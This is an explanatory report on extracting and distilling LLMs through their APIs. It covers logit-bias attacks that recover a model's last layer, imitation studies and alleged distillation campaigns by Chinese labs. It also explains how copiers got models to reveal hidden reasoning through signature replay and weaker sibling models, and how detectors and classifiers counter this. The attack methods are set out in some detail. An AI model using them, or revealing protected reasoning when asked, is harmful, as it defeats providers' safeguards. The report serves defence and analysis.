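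Before it chooses a token, the model holds a list of d numbers, called its hidden state. The size of this list, d, is the model's internal width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state h by a fixed table of weights W to produce a score, or logit, for each of the m tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · h

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so it produces 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, and the scores can't vary independently. In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three, every set of three scores the model can produce lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. The scores from two different prompts fix that plane, and the scores for any third prompt are a weighted sum of those two sets.

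To find the width, d, the attacker collects complete score lists for many random prompts and counts how many are independent. Once there are more than d lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at almost exactly that number. A narrower model therefore takes fewer queries.

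The attacker can also use the same lists to recover the last layer, up to an unknown d × d matrix G. The lists all lie in the space spanned by the columns of W, so a standard matrix decomposition gives W · G. The attacker can't determine G from the scores, because the model would give identical outputs if the last layer were W · G and the earlier layers produced G⁻¹ · h.

Commercial APIs didn't return complete score lists. Some returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often. The attacker could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's normal first choice, R. If y is the log-probability that the API returns, the original difference in score between token i and R is

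z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query thus reveals four scores, so recovering the whole layer takes roughly d × m / 4 queries. For a model with a width (d) of 1,024 and a vocabulary (m) of about 50,000, that is about 12.8 million queries. The researchers report using fewer than 20 million for OpenAI's ada model, which had a width of 1,024, and fewer than 40 million for babbage, which was twice as wide. Because the queries were tiny, recovering the layer cost only $4 for ada and $12 for babbage.

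The researchers found only the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that extracting the full layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

Nobody can run a model with just its last layer. In the LLaMA version above, W holds about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or roughly 2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because their computation is nonlinear. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes complete recovery as still impractical for models with billions of parameters. The width is useful mainly to a competitor who wants to guess the model's size.

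After the researchers privately warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the paper's suggested fixes is to stop customers from combining token biases with log-probabilities in the same query. The attack still works without the log-probabilities, but costs about ten times as much.

Parameter recovery could expose much more of some specialised models. A company may take a public model, leave its weights unchanged, and train only a new last layer on private data. An attacker who knows the public model can compute h for any input. Each exact output score then gives one linear equation, and about d well-chosen queries determine the whole private layer. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack of this kind. This attack doesn't apply directly if the company has also adjusted the earlier layers or if its API returns only labels.

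### Does a copy learn ability or style?

A low price means little if the copy performs poorly, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that cheap copies of general models mostly do. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

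The students' scores on tests of factual knowledge and coding did not improve, however, and some fell as the researchers added data. The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, a student's answer also did 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on the most data. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise often missed the mistakes in these confident answers.

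But the same researchers got much better results when they copied a single skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and trained new student models on them.

| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

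ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed nearly two thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a much stronger base model was fairly safe from imitation. They thought a company that tuned an off-the-shelf model on private data might be more vulnerable. Google's analysts gave a similar warning to businesses with custom models almost three years later.

Later studies show that copying can transfer more than style. Zhao and colleagues cite several in which distilled models matched or beat closed models on relevant benchmarks, often with little training data. Those benchmarks are better evidence than crowdworkers' impressions, although they cover only the skills they test. Tu and colleagues' chemistry student model more than doubled its score by training on a specialist's answers, which it couldn't have done by copying only the specialist's style.

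Better starting models explain part of the change. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data, and copiers can now download base models that are only months behind the frontier. The training data has also improved. Copiers in 2023 often used whatever conversations they could find. Later researchers collected worked solutions to hard problems and removed the wrong ones where they could check them. Such data can be expensive even when N is small. Pei and colleagues' set had 192,000 mathematics solutions. If each were 10,000 tokens long, the answers would cost about $38,000 at Opus 5.5's price, nearly as much as the million shorter exchanges.

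The earlier findings about tasks outside the copied skill still hold. The chemistry student model got worse at unrelated tasks, just as the broad imitations had lost factual accuracy. A few thousand good answers can transfer a narrow skill, but nobody has shown that they can transfer a frontier model's general ability.

### Models that return scores

Specialised models often return a score for each possible answer because customers may want a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues measured how much a student gains from training on these scores and how much it loses if the developer adds random noise.

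The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Qwen2.5-7B is a general-purpose model, but here it did the kind of job a specialised model does, choosing from a short list of answers. The copier submitted 12,042 questions and received a score for each option, but was not told which option was correct. Three smaller student models were trained on the scores and then evaluated on a separate test. In the noisy version, the developer added enough noise to reduce the teacher's own accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%.

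| Student | Before copying | After copying clean scores | After copying noisy scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

Students trained on clean scores each closed between a quarter and a half of their gap to the teacher. Strong noise wiped out the two larger students' gains. Milder noise, which left the teacher at 68.2%, had little effect on those gains. With 2,000 test questions, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

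The noise would also make the answers worse for paying customers, so Wang and colleagues would apply it only to accounts the developer already suspects. A copier can reduce the noise by asking the same question several times and averaging the scores. If each answer carries independent noise with variance σ², the average of r answers has a variance of σ²/r. In a separate experiment with an image classifier, a student trained on single noisy answers scored 50.0%. It scored 56.9% with four repeats, 59.2% with eight and 60.4% with sixteen, almost the same as the 60.5% it scored without noise. The developer can prevent this by giving identical questions identical noise, which held the student to 50.3% after sixteen repeats. The copier would then have to reword each question to get new noise.

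Repeating each query sixteen times would raise the cost of 20,000 labels from $0.70 to about $11 at Haiku 5.5's price, which is too little to deter anyone. Against the lender that charges $1 per assessment, the cost would rise from $20,000 to $320,000. In both cases the copier would have to send 320,000 queries instead of 20,000. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the noise with limits on how many queries an account can make.

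## Which models have been copied so far

Most public evidence about real extraction campaigns comes from companies that say copiers targeted them, and outsiders can rarely check these companies' logs. A provider can see that thousands of accounts are sending unusual prompts, but it has to investigate who controls those accounts and may get it wrong. To show that its answers were used to train a particular student model and improved it, the provider usually has to know what happened inside the copier's laboratory.

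### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic alleged that the 16 million exchanges with Claude it reported in February 2026 passed through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

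Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, and it has a stake because it competes with these laboratories and used the same post to argue for American chip export controls. But its claims are specific enough that the accused could rebut many of them if they were false.

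When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This supports the view that copiers prefer newer models, although more than half of the traffic stayed where it was. Anthropic doesn't name the new model, so the episode provides little evidence about whether MiniMax preferred large models to small ones.

Anthropic's second account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies against its large Opus models. All counts below are minimums.

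| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |
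| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but many were not examples for a student model to imitate. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. It believes Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But the counts leave out transcripts that laboratories bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

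Even an accurate count would only roughly measure what a laboratory gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that adding another model's outputs to training is itself a research problem, and that outputs from some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse.

The most complete allegation concerns Alibaba. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, then converted the transcripts into training data for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If Anthropic is right, these Qwen models were trained on the outputs of two flagship-class models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Anthropic gives no measurement of how much this training improved Qwen.

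An API provider doesn't normally see a customer's training runs, but in some of these cases the accused companies used Claude for their own engineering. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs. From such sessions, Anthropic could have seen directly how the company used Claude's answers, instead of having to guess from the prompts.

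### Why copiers chose expensive models

At the prices and lengths assumed in the previous section, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost more than $6 million with Opus 5.5 and about $160,000 with Haiku 5.5. If Alibaba paid anything like the list price for Opus, it must have thought the stronger model's answers were worth many times more than Haiku's.

It may not have paid that much. Anthropic says the proxy services that resell access to Claude often use stolen credit cards and API keys. The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that Chinese companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A copier who uses somebody else's API key, or pays a flat fee, has little reason to choose a model like Haiku over Opus for its lower price per token. This weakens the argument that small siblings attract copiers because they are cheap.

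Safeguards also affected which models copiers chose. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu first tried to distil cyber skills from Fable, the most capable Claude model available to the general public. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attack until Zhipu gave up on that model. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. They collected solutions to hacking exercises from the other laboratory's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

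This is the best support so far for OpenAI's argument that copiers will move to the least protected provider. But Zhipu moved to another flagship and an older Opus model, and nothing suggests it considered a small or specialised model. Anthropic also reports no attempts on Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Copiers apparently want the strongest model they can reach that will answer their questions.

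On 12 October Anthropic again said that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Some suspicion also comes from outside the frontier laboratories. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, researchers at Graphistry, which had evaluated the earlier GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity investigations, suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation. A model's behavior is weaker evidence than a provider's logs, because a model can also pick up another model's habits from text people have posted online.

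### Small models on the government's lists

The most direct evidence about small siblings comes from the September advisory by the three American agencies, which lists the models that each accused company allegedly distilled. The table below shows how many model names the advisory gives for five companies, and which of them are small siblings. Sonnet, Anthropic's middle size, doesn't count as small.

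| Company | Period | Small siblings listed | All names listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | 12 |
| Moonshot | since mid-2025 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, Grok Code Fast-1 | 18 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini | 9 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | none | 4 |
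| MiniMax | late 2025 | none | 6 |

The agencies name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for a sixth company, Z.ai, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

If the lists are right, copiers have already collected answers from small models made by all four of the American developers involved. About a fifth of the names in the table belong to such models. Their share of the copying may be different, because the lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun give no volumes. A model that received a thousand test prompts would look the same as one that received ten million.

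The lists also omit what each model was used for. A copier might have the flagship write solutions and a cheaper model sort the prompts by subject, discard broken answers or grade the rest. Zhipu used Opus 4.6 in a distillation campaign mainly as a grader. A copier may also query every model in a family to compare them before choosing a teacher. The agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one. If the new route doesn't offer the same model, the system might use a smaller one.

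The agencies are a little more specific about StepFun, alleging that it used data from the listed models, including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model. These two smaller models could plausibly have contributed to the improvement, since in the experiments described earlier a modest teacher sometimes worked nearly as well as a much larger one. But StepFun also allegedly used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the advisory doesn't separate the models' contributions.

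The lists also contain mistakes, or at least loose descriptions:

- DeepSeek's period ends in mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.
- The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released both before Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, so this could only be true of later updates.
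- OpenAI had no products called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.
- Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which is a nickname for the same model.
- Moonshot's list also includes GPT-3, a model from 2020 that would have had little to teach anyone by mid-2025.

The accusations could still be true, since the agencies may have combined reports from several companies that used different names and dates. But two of the three small models on DeepSeek's list have garbled names, so the list is poor evidence about small models in particular. StepFun's list is better evidence because all the names on it are real and the dates fit.

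The agencies' account is also in some tension with Anthropic's. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which would have the logs, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt by Zhipu to distil Fable. Both accounts could be true if they cover different evidence, but they don't confirm each other on this point.

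Moonshot's list includes one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its permissive Apache 2.0 licence meant that Moonshot needed no fraudulent accounts to use it. Its inclusion fits the earlier argument that a copier who wants a modest teacher can often use a free one, but it is not evidence of how exposed small closed models are.

Together, the lists are fairly good evidence that copiers have queried smaller versions of frontier models, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted to copy those versions for their own sake. Anthropic's account of its Opus models, which gives exchange counts and describes the methods, is a better guide to what the copiers valued most.

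### Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning

A small sibling can also help someone copy its flagship. The clearest example comes from attempts to obtain hidden reasoning.

Some providers send the customer's program an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the program returns with its next request so that the model can continue its work without the provider storing the reasoning. The customer can't read this copy. But in the campaign OpenAI described on 30 September, operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt and transcribe it.

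OpenAI first saw this activity at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. It eventually linked more than 15,000 users to related prompts, and it says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI wasn't sure whether all the operators belonged to one group, but it attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot.

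OpenAI published less evidence for its attribution than Anthropic had. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in the company's post, and OpenAI told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". The company also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how often they worked or which models the operators targeted. The post is therefore evidence of another attempt to copy OpenAI's models, but it doesn't identify any model that was copied.

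Anthropic had described a very similar trick earlier in September. Its API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that it can later use to look up Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Two companies have now accused Moonshot of nearly the same method, which is more persuasive than either accusation alone. But the frontier labs share intelligence about distillation with one another, so the two attributions may not be fully independent.

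*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, provides independent evidence that the method worked. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, they gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the researchers reported the problem and the providers acknowledged it, the same attacks no longer worked.

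Developers therefore have more reason to protect a flagship's small siblings than the value of copying those siblings would suggest. Suppose a small model writes mediocre code but can read the flagship's encrypted reasoning and reveals it more readily than the flagship does. A copier could use the small model to obtain much better training data than it could write itself. If the developer gave the small model weak protections because it assumed nobody would want to copy it, copiers could extract the flagship's reasoning. Some of the small models on the government's lists could have been used this way, although nothing in the lists indicates that they were.

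### How the accused have responded

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when the American agencies published their advisory on 8 September, according to the AP report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

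The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that companies around the world use, and said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. According to the summary in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also complained that Washington was using its security agencies to intervene in ordinary commerce on behalf of private companies.

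The charge of double standards has some merit. American developers do train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, as Thinking Machines reportedly did with Kimi K2.5. But they can do this without creating false identities, and the model's licence often permits it. Anthropic's complaint concerns fraudulent accounts, stolen credentials and a breach of its terms, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

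*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, makes the better objection that the advisory provided no evidence. In the advisory, the agencies list models without explaining how they know that anyone distilled them. The objection applies less strongly to Anthropic, which described account pools, prompts and methods in some detail but also kept its logs private.

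There are also fewer separate American accusations than there appear to be. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made its charge in April, after OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If officials relied partly on what the companies told them, the memo and the advisory repeat some of the same evidence. CNAS points out that Google, which also has extensive logs, has named nobody.

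There is good evidence that somebody ran large campaigns against frontier models, and reasonably good evidence that some Chinese laboratories were involved. There is far less evidence about how much their models improved.

### Smaller firms and specialised products

All of the American models in these accounts belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. The forecast was about other businesses, and evidence about them is more likely to come from lawsuits than from threat reports.

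One lawsuit alleges something close to model copying. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers doctors' questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It accused Pathway of using deceptive prompts to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

This resembles Google's forecast in one respect, because the alleged copier competed directly with a company that had a specialised product. But OpenEvidence accused Pathway of seeking its system prompt, and copying a set of instructions is much easier than distillation. A single successful reply can reveal the whole prompt, without training a student model. The prompt is also worth less by itself, because it contains none of what a model may have learned from the developer's own data. The case is therefore evidence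 that competitors may probe specialised AI products, but not that anyone has cloned a specialised model.

Small firms are also much less likely than frontier laboratories to notice extraction. Anthropic's February post describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own. Anthropic recognised a campaign only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company has to compare prompts across accounts to see such a pattern, and many small firms have nobody assigned to do this.

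Copying a narrow skill also leaves a less noticeable pattern of queries. Collecting the 20,000 labels needed to copy the complaint sorter in the previous section's example would take about 667 queries a day for a month. A complaint-sorting service could get that many from one medium-sized customer. Alibaba's attack on Anthropic allegedly reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a much more obvious warning than a small firm should expect.

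A small company that discovers its model has been copied may prefer to keep quiet, because an announcement would tell customers and investors that a competitor might soon offer the same product for less. It might still sue, but only if it could identify the copier and afford the case. Frontier laboratories have more reason to publicise extraction, since they want governments to act against foreign rivals and other laboratories to share intelligence.

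If small firms rarely notice when their models are copied, a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that no copying has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that copiers had cloned the models of 40 small firms, that each firm had a 5% chance of noticing, and that a firm that noticed had a 50% chance of saying so publicly. Each copy would then have a 2.5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the 40 did would be 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. Silence would be certain if nobody had copied a small firm's model, so hearing nothing should raise the odds of that explanation, relative to 40 secret copies, by a factor of less than three. If each firm instead had an 80% chance of noticing, the chance of silence would be practically zero.

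Developers run the small siblings of their flagship models on the same monitored platforms as the flagships, so Anthropic can look for distillation of Haiku with the same tools it uses for Opus. It reports 190 million exchanges in campaigns against Opus models and describes no campaign against Haiku. That is real evidence that copiers have mostly targeted other models, and much stronger evidence than a lack of reports from a company that has never checked. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's investigators may watch their most valuable models more closely, and StepFun, which the agencies accuse of distilling Haiku 4.5, isn't among the seven companies in Anthropic's account.

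## What an API should return and how extraction is detected

A small firm may never learn that someone is copying its model, but it can control how much information each answer reveals. It can also limit how many queries each customer makes, look for accounts that work together, and send worse answers to customers it suspects of copying. These defences also make the service somewhat worse for honest customers, and a copier with enough accounts can weaken most of them.

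### Output scores

Many providers can stop returning output scores and lose very little. Copiers can use these scores to train a student model or to recover a model's last layer, and both are harder if the API returns only the answer.

Some customers need to know how confident the model is. A hospital might want a doctor to review every diagnosis in which the model has less than 90% confidence, and it can't apply that rule if the API returns only the diagnosis. The provider could add a broad band, such as "confident" or "uncertain". The hospital could use the band to decide which cases to review, and a student model would learn much less from it than from an exact probability.

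Language models usually choose their words at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so a copier can estimate a missing score by asking the same question many times. If the true probability is p and the copier asks r times, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / r)

If the medical model answers "benign" with a probability of 0.55, a copier can estimate that probability to within about 0.05 by repeating the query a hundred times. The copier then needs a hundred queries to learn roughly what one query with scores would reveal. Repeating queries doesn't work on a classifier that always returns its top label, but the labels may be all the copier needs, as they would be for the complaint sorter. A provider whose customers ignore the scores should drop them, but shouldn't expect this to protect a narrow model.

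### Reasoning traces

A provider can show the model's full reasoning, show a summary, or return only the final answer. A full trace helps a customer find the step where the model misread a figure, and a summary may leave out that step. When the reasoning is hidden, customers also pay for tokens they can't check. But traces can contain confidential instructions or private details from a user's documents, so providers would have some reason to hide them even if nobody copied models.

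In an internal study that it described on 20 November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how much a copier gains from the full reasoning trace. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on what a customer normally sees, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and the teacher's tool use. The other was trained on the exact reasoning traces.

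After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on full traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on traces now led only with the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same finding more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher inference budgets, meaning more computation per answer.

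OpenAI takes the study as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That is a fair reading for a copier who only does supervised fine-tuning, but a weaker one for a well-equipped laboratory, which can run its own reinforcement learning and may recover most of the difference. The study also measures only what reasoning traces add to the visible output. A student model could still learn a lot from the answers, summaries and tool use that OpenAI shows to every customer. OpenAI ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning hidden, so an outside replication would be useful.

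Hiding the reasoning only helps if customers can't extract it. OpenAI now trains its models to refuse requests to reveal it. Classifiers, which are smaller models that flag suspicious text, check incoming requests and outgoing text, including anything the model passes to a tool. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the API also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed.

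OpenAI tested these defences with AI attackers that adapted to the system's responses. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the attackers had no inside access and that the results pool six attacking models.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
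| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If real attacks succeeded at these rates, a copier who wanted 10,000 traces from earlier requests would have needed about 18,500 attempts before and would need 5 million now. That many attempts would be expensive and hard to conceal. The result is self-reported, but the attackers adapted, which makes it better evidence than a test with a fixed list of prompts. Automated attackers may still miss attacks that a patient human team would find. The model also changed along with the safeguards, so OpenAI's new defences may not explain the whole drop in success rate.

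Anthropic's evidence comes from real traffic. The Straits Times reported that, on 12 October, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude, and that its safeguards wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the fullest account, from the French technology site KultureGeek, says Anthropic did this by restricting where reasoning traces can go, adding classifiers for extraction attempts, and closing networks of fake accounts faster. The classifiers catch, for example, requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or reproduce it inside tags.

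The classifier works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains this design as a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. An earlier classifier that read both sides of every conversation had more than halved successful jailbreaks, but it increased compute use by 50%. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The first classifier can be oversensitive because exchanges it wrongly flags are checked again, not refused outright. Suppose the first stage adds 1% to the compute needed to run the model and passes on 5% of exchanges, and the second stage would add 50% if it read everything. Together they add 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.5%.

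Anthropic measured the fall itself, and it can only count extraction that it recognises. If some copiers found a method it doesn't detect, the total would omit their tokens and the fall would look larger than it was. Some copiers may also have moved to another provider. The result is more credible because the attackers were real and had every reason to adapt, and because Anthropic had internal and external testers attack the classifiers, then fixed the gaps they found. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt on the new system. It also doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

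Some of this protection has made extra work for honest developers. API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Developers sometimes make these changes for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, and several had to rework their software.

None of this does much to protect a specialised model that returns a label or a number. The complaint sorter has no reasoning worth stealing, and the lender's rival wants the credit assessments themselves.

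### Usage limits

A provider can cap an account's daily requests or its spending, which forces a copier to take longer or use more accounts. Collecting N answers in D days under a cap of c requests a day takes at least N / (c × D) accounts. A million answers in 30 days would take at least 34 accounts with a cap of 1,000 requests a day, and 334 with a cap of 100.

A cap that low would also drive away many legitimate customers. Someone who sorts a year's backlog of complaints over a weekend sends about as many requests as a copier. For a narrow model, no cap may be able to separate the two, because a copier needs no more requests a day than a good customer might send.

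Large-scale copiers already send very few requests from each account. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, too few to reach any workable cap. Resellers supply such accounts. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" and says they spread traffic over its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a limit on only one of these channels is easy to avoid.

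The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic applies caps mainly to persistent abusers, alongside bans. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. When blocked requests were free, a copier could try hundreds of wordings and pay only for the ones that worked.

The charge is probably too small to matter much to either side. If Anthropic bills only for the prompt, a million blocked requests of 500 tokens each would cost $2,000 at Opus 5.5's price. If the stated error rate holds for an honest customer who sends a million such requests, at most about 1,000 would be blocked by mistake. The customer would pay $2 for those, and the missing answers would be a bigger nuisance than the charge.

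### Detection across accounts

A provider can compare requests across accounts for shared payment methods and matching timing patterns, as well as similar wording. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts by combining such signals, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. These figures are evidence of effort, but they don't measure what share of copiers either company catches.

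The requests alone can be enough for a simple detector. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take a window of 1,500 queries and ask whether the window as a whole resembles past traffic from honest users. The detector passes each query through a small open embedding model and then computes a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in words is

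MMD² = (average similarity among past queries) + (average similarity among new queries) − 2 × (average similarity between past and new)

If the new queries come from the same mix as the past ones, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among past queries, 0.70 among new ones, and 0.64 between the two groups. The result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.02. To decide whether 0.02 is suspicious, the provider compares many pairs of windows of honest queries and sets the alarm at a level that only 5% of those pairs exceed, so it doesn't need any examples of attacks.

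Liu and colleagues tried this on 14 combinations of extraction queries and normal queries. The attacks included Krishna and colleagues' method of copying BERT models and Birch and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT. The table below shows how often the detector and two older methods, which the researchers adapted to the same task, raised an alarm. The older methods are PRADA, an early detector of model extraction, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

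| Share of queries from the attacker | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

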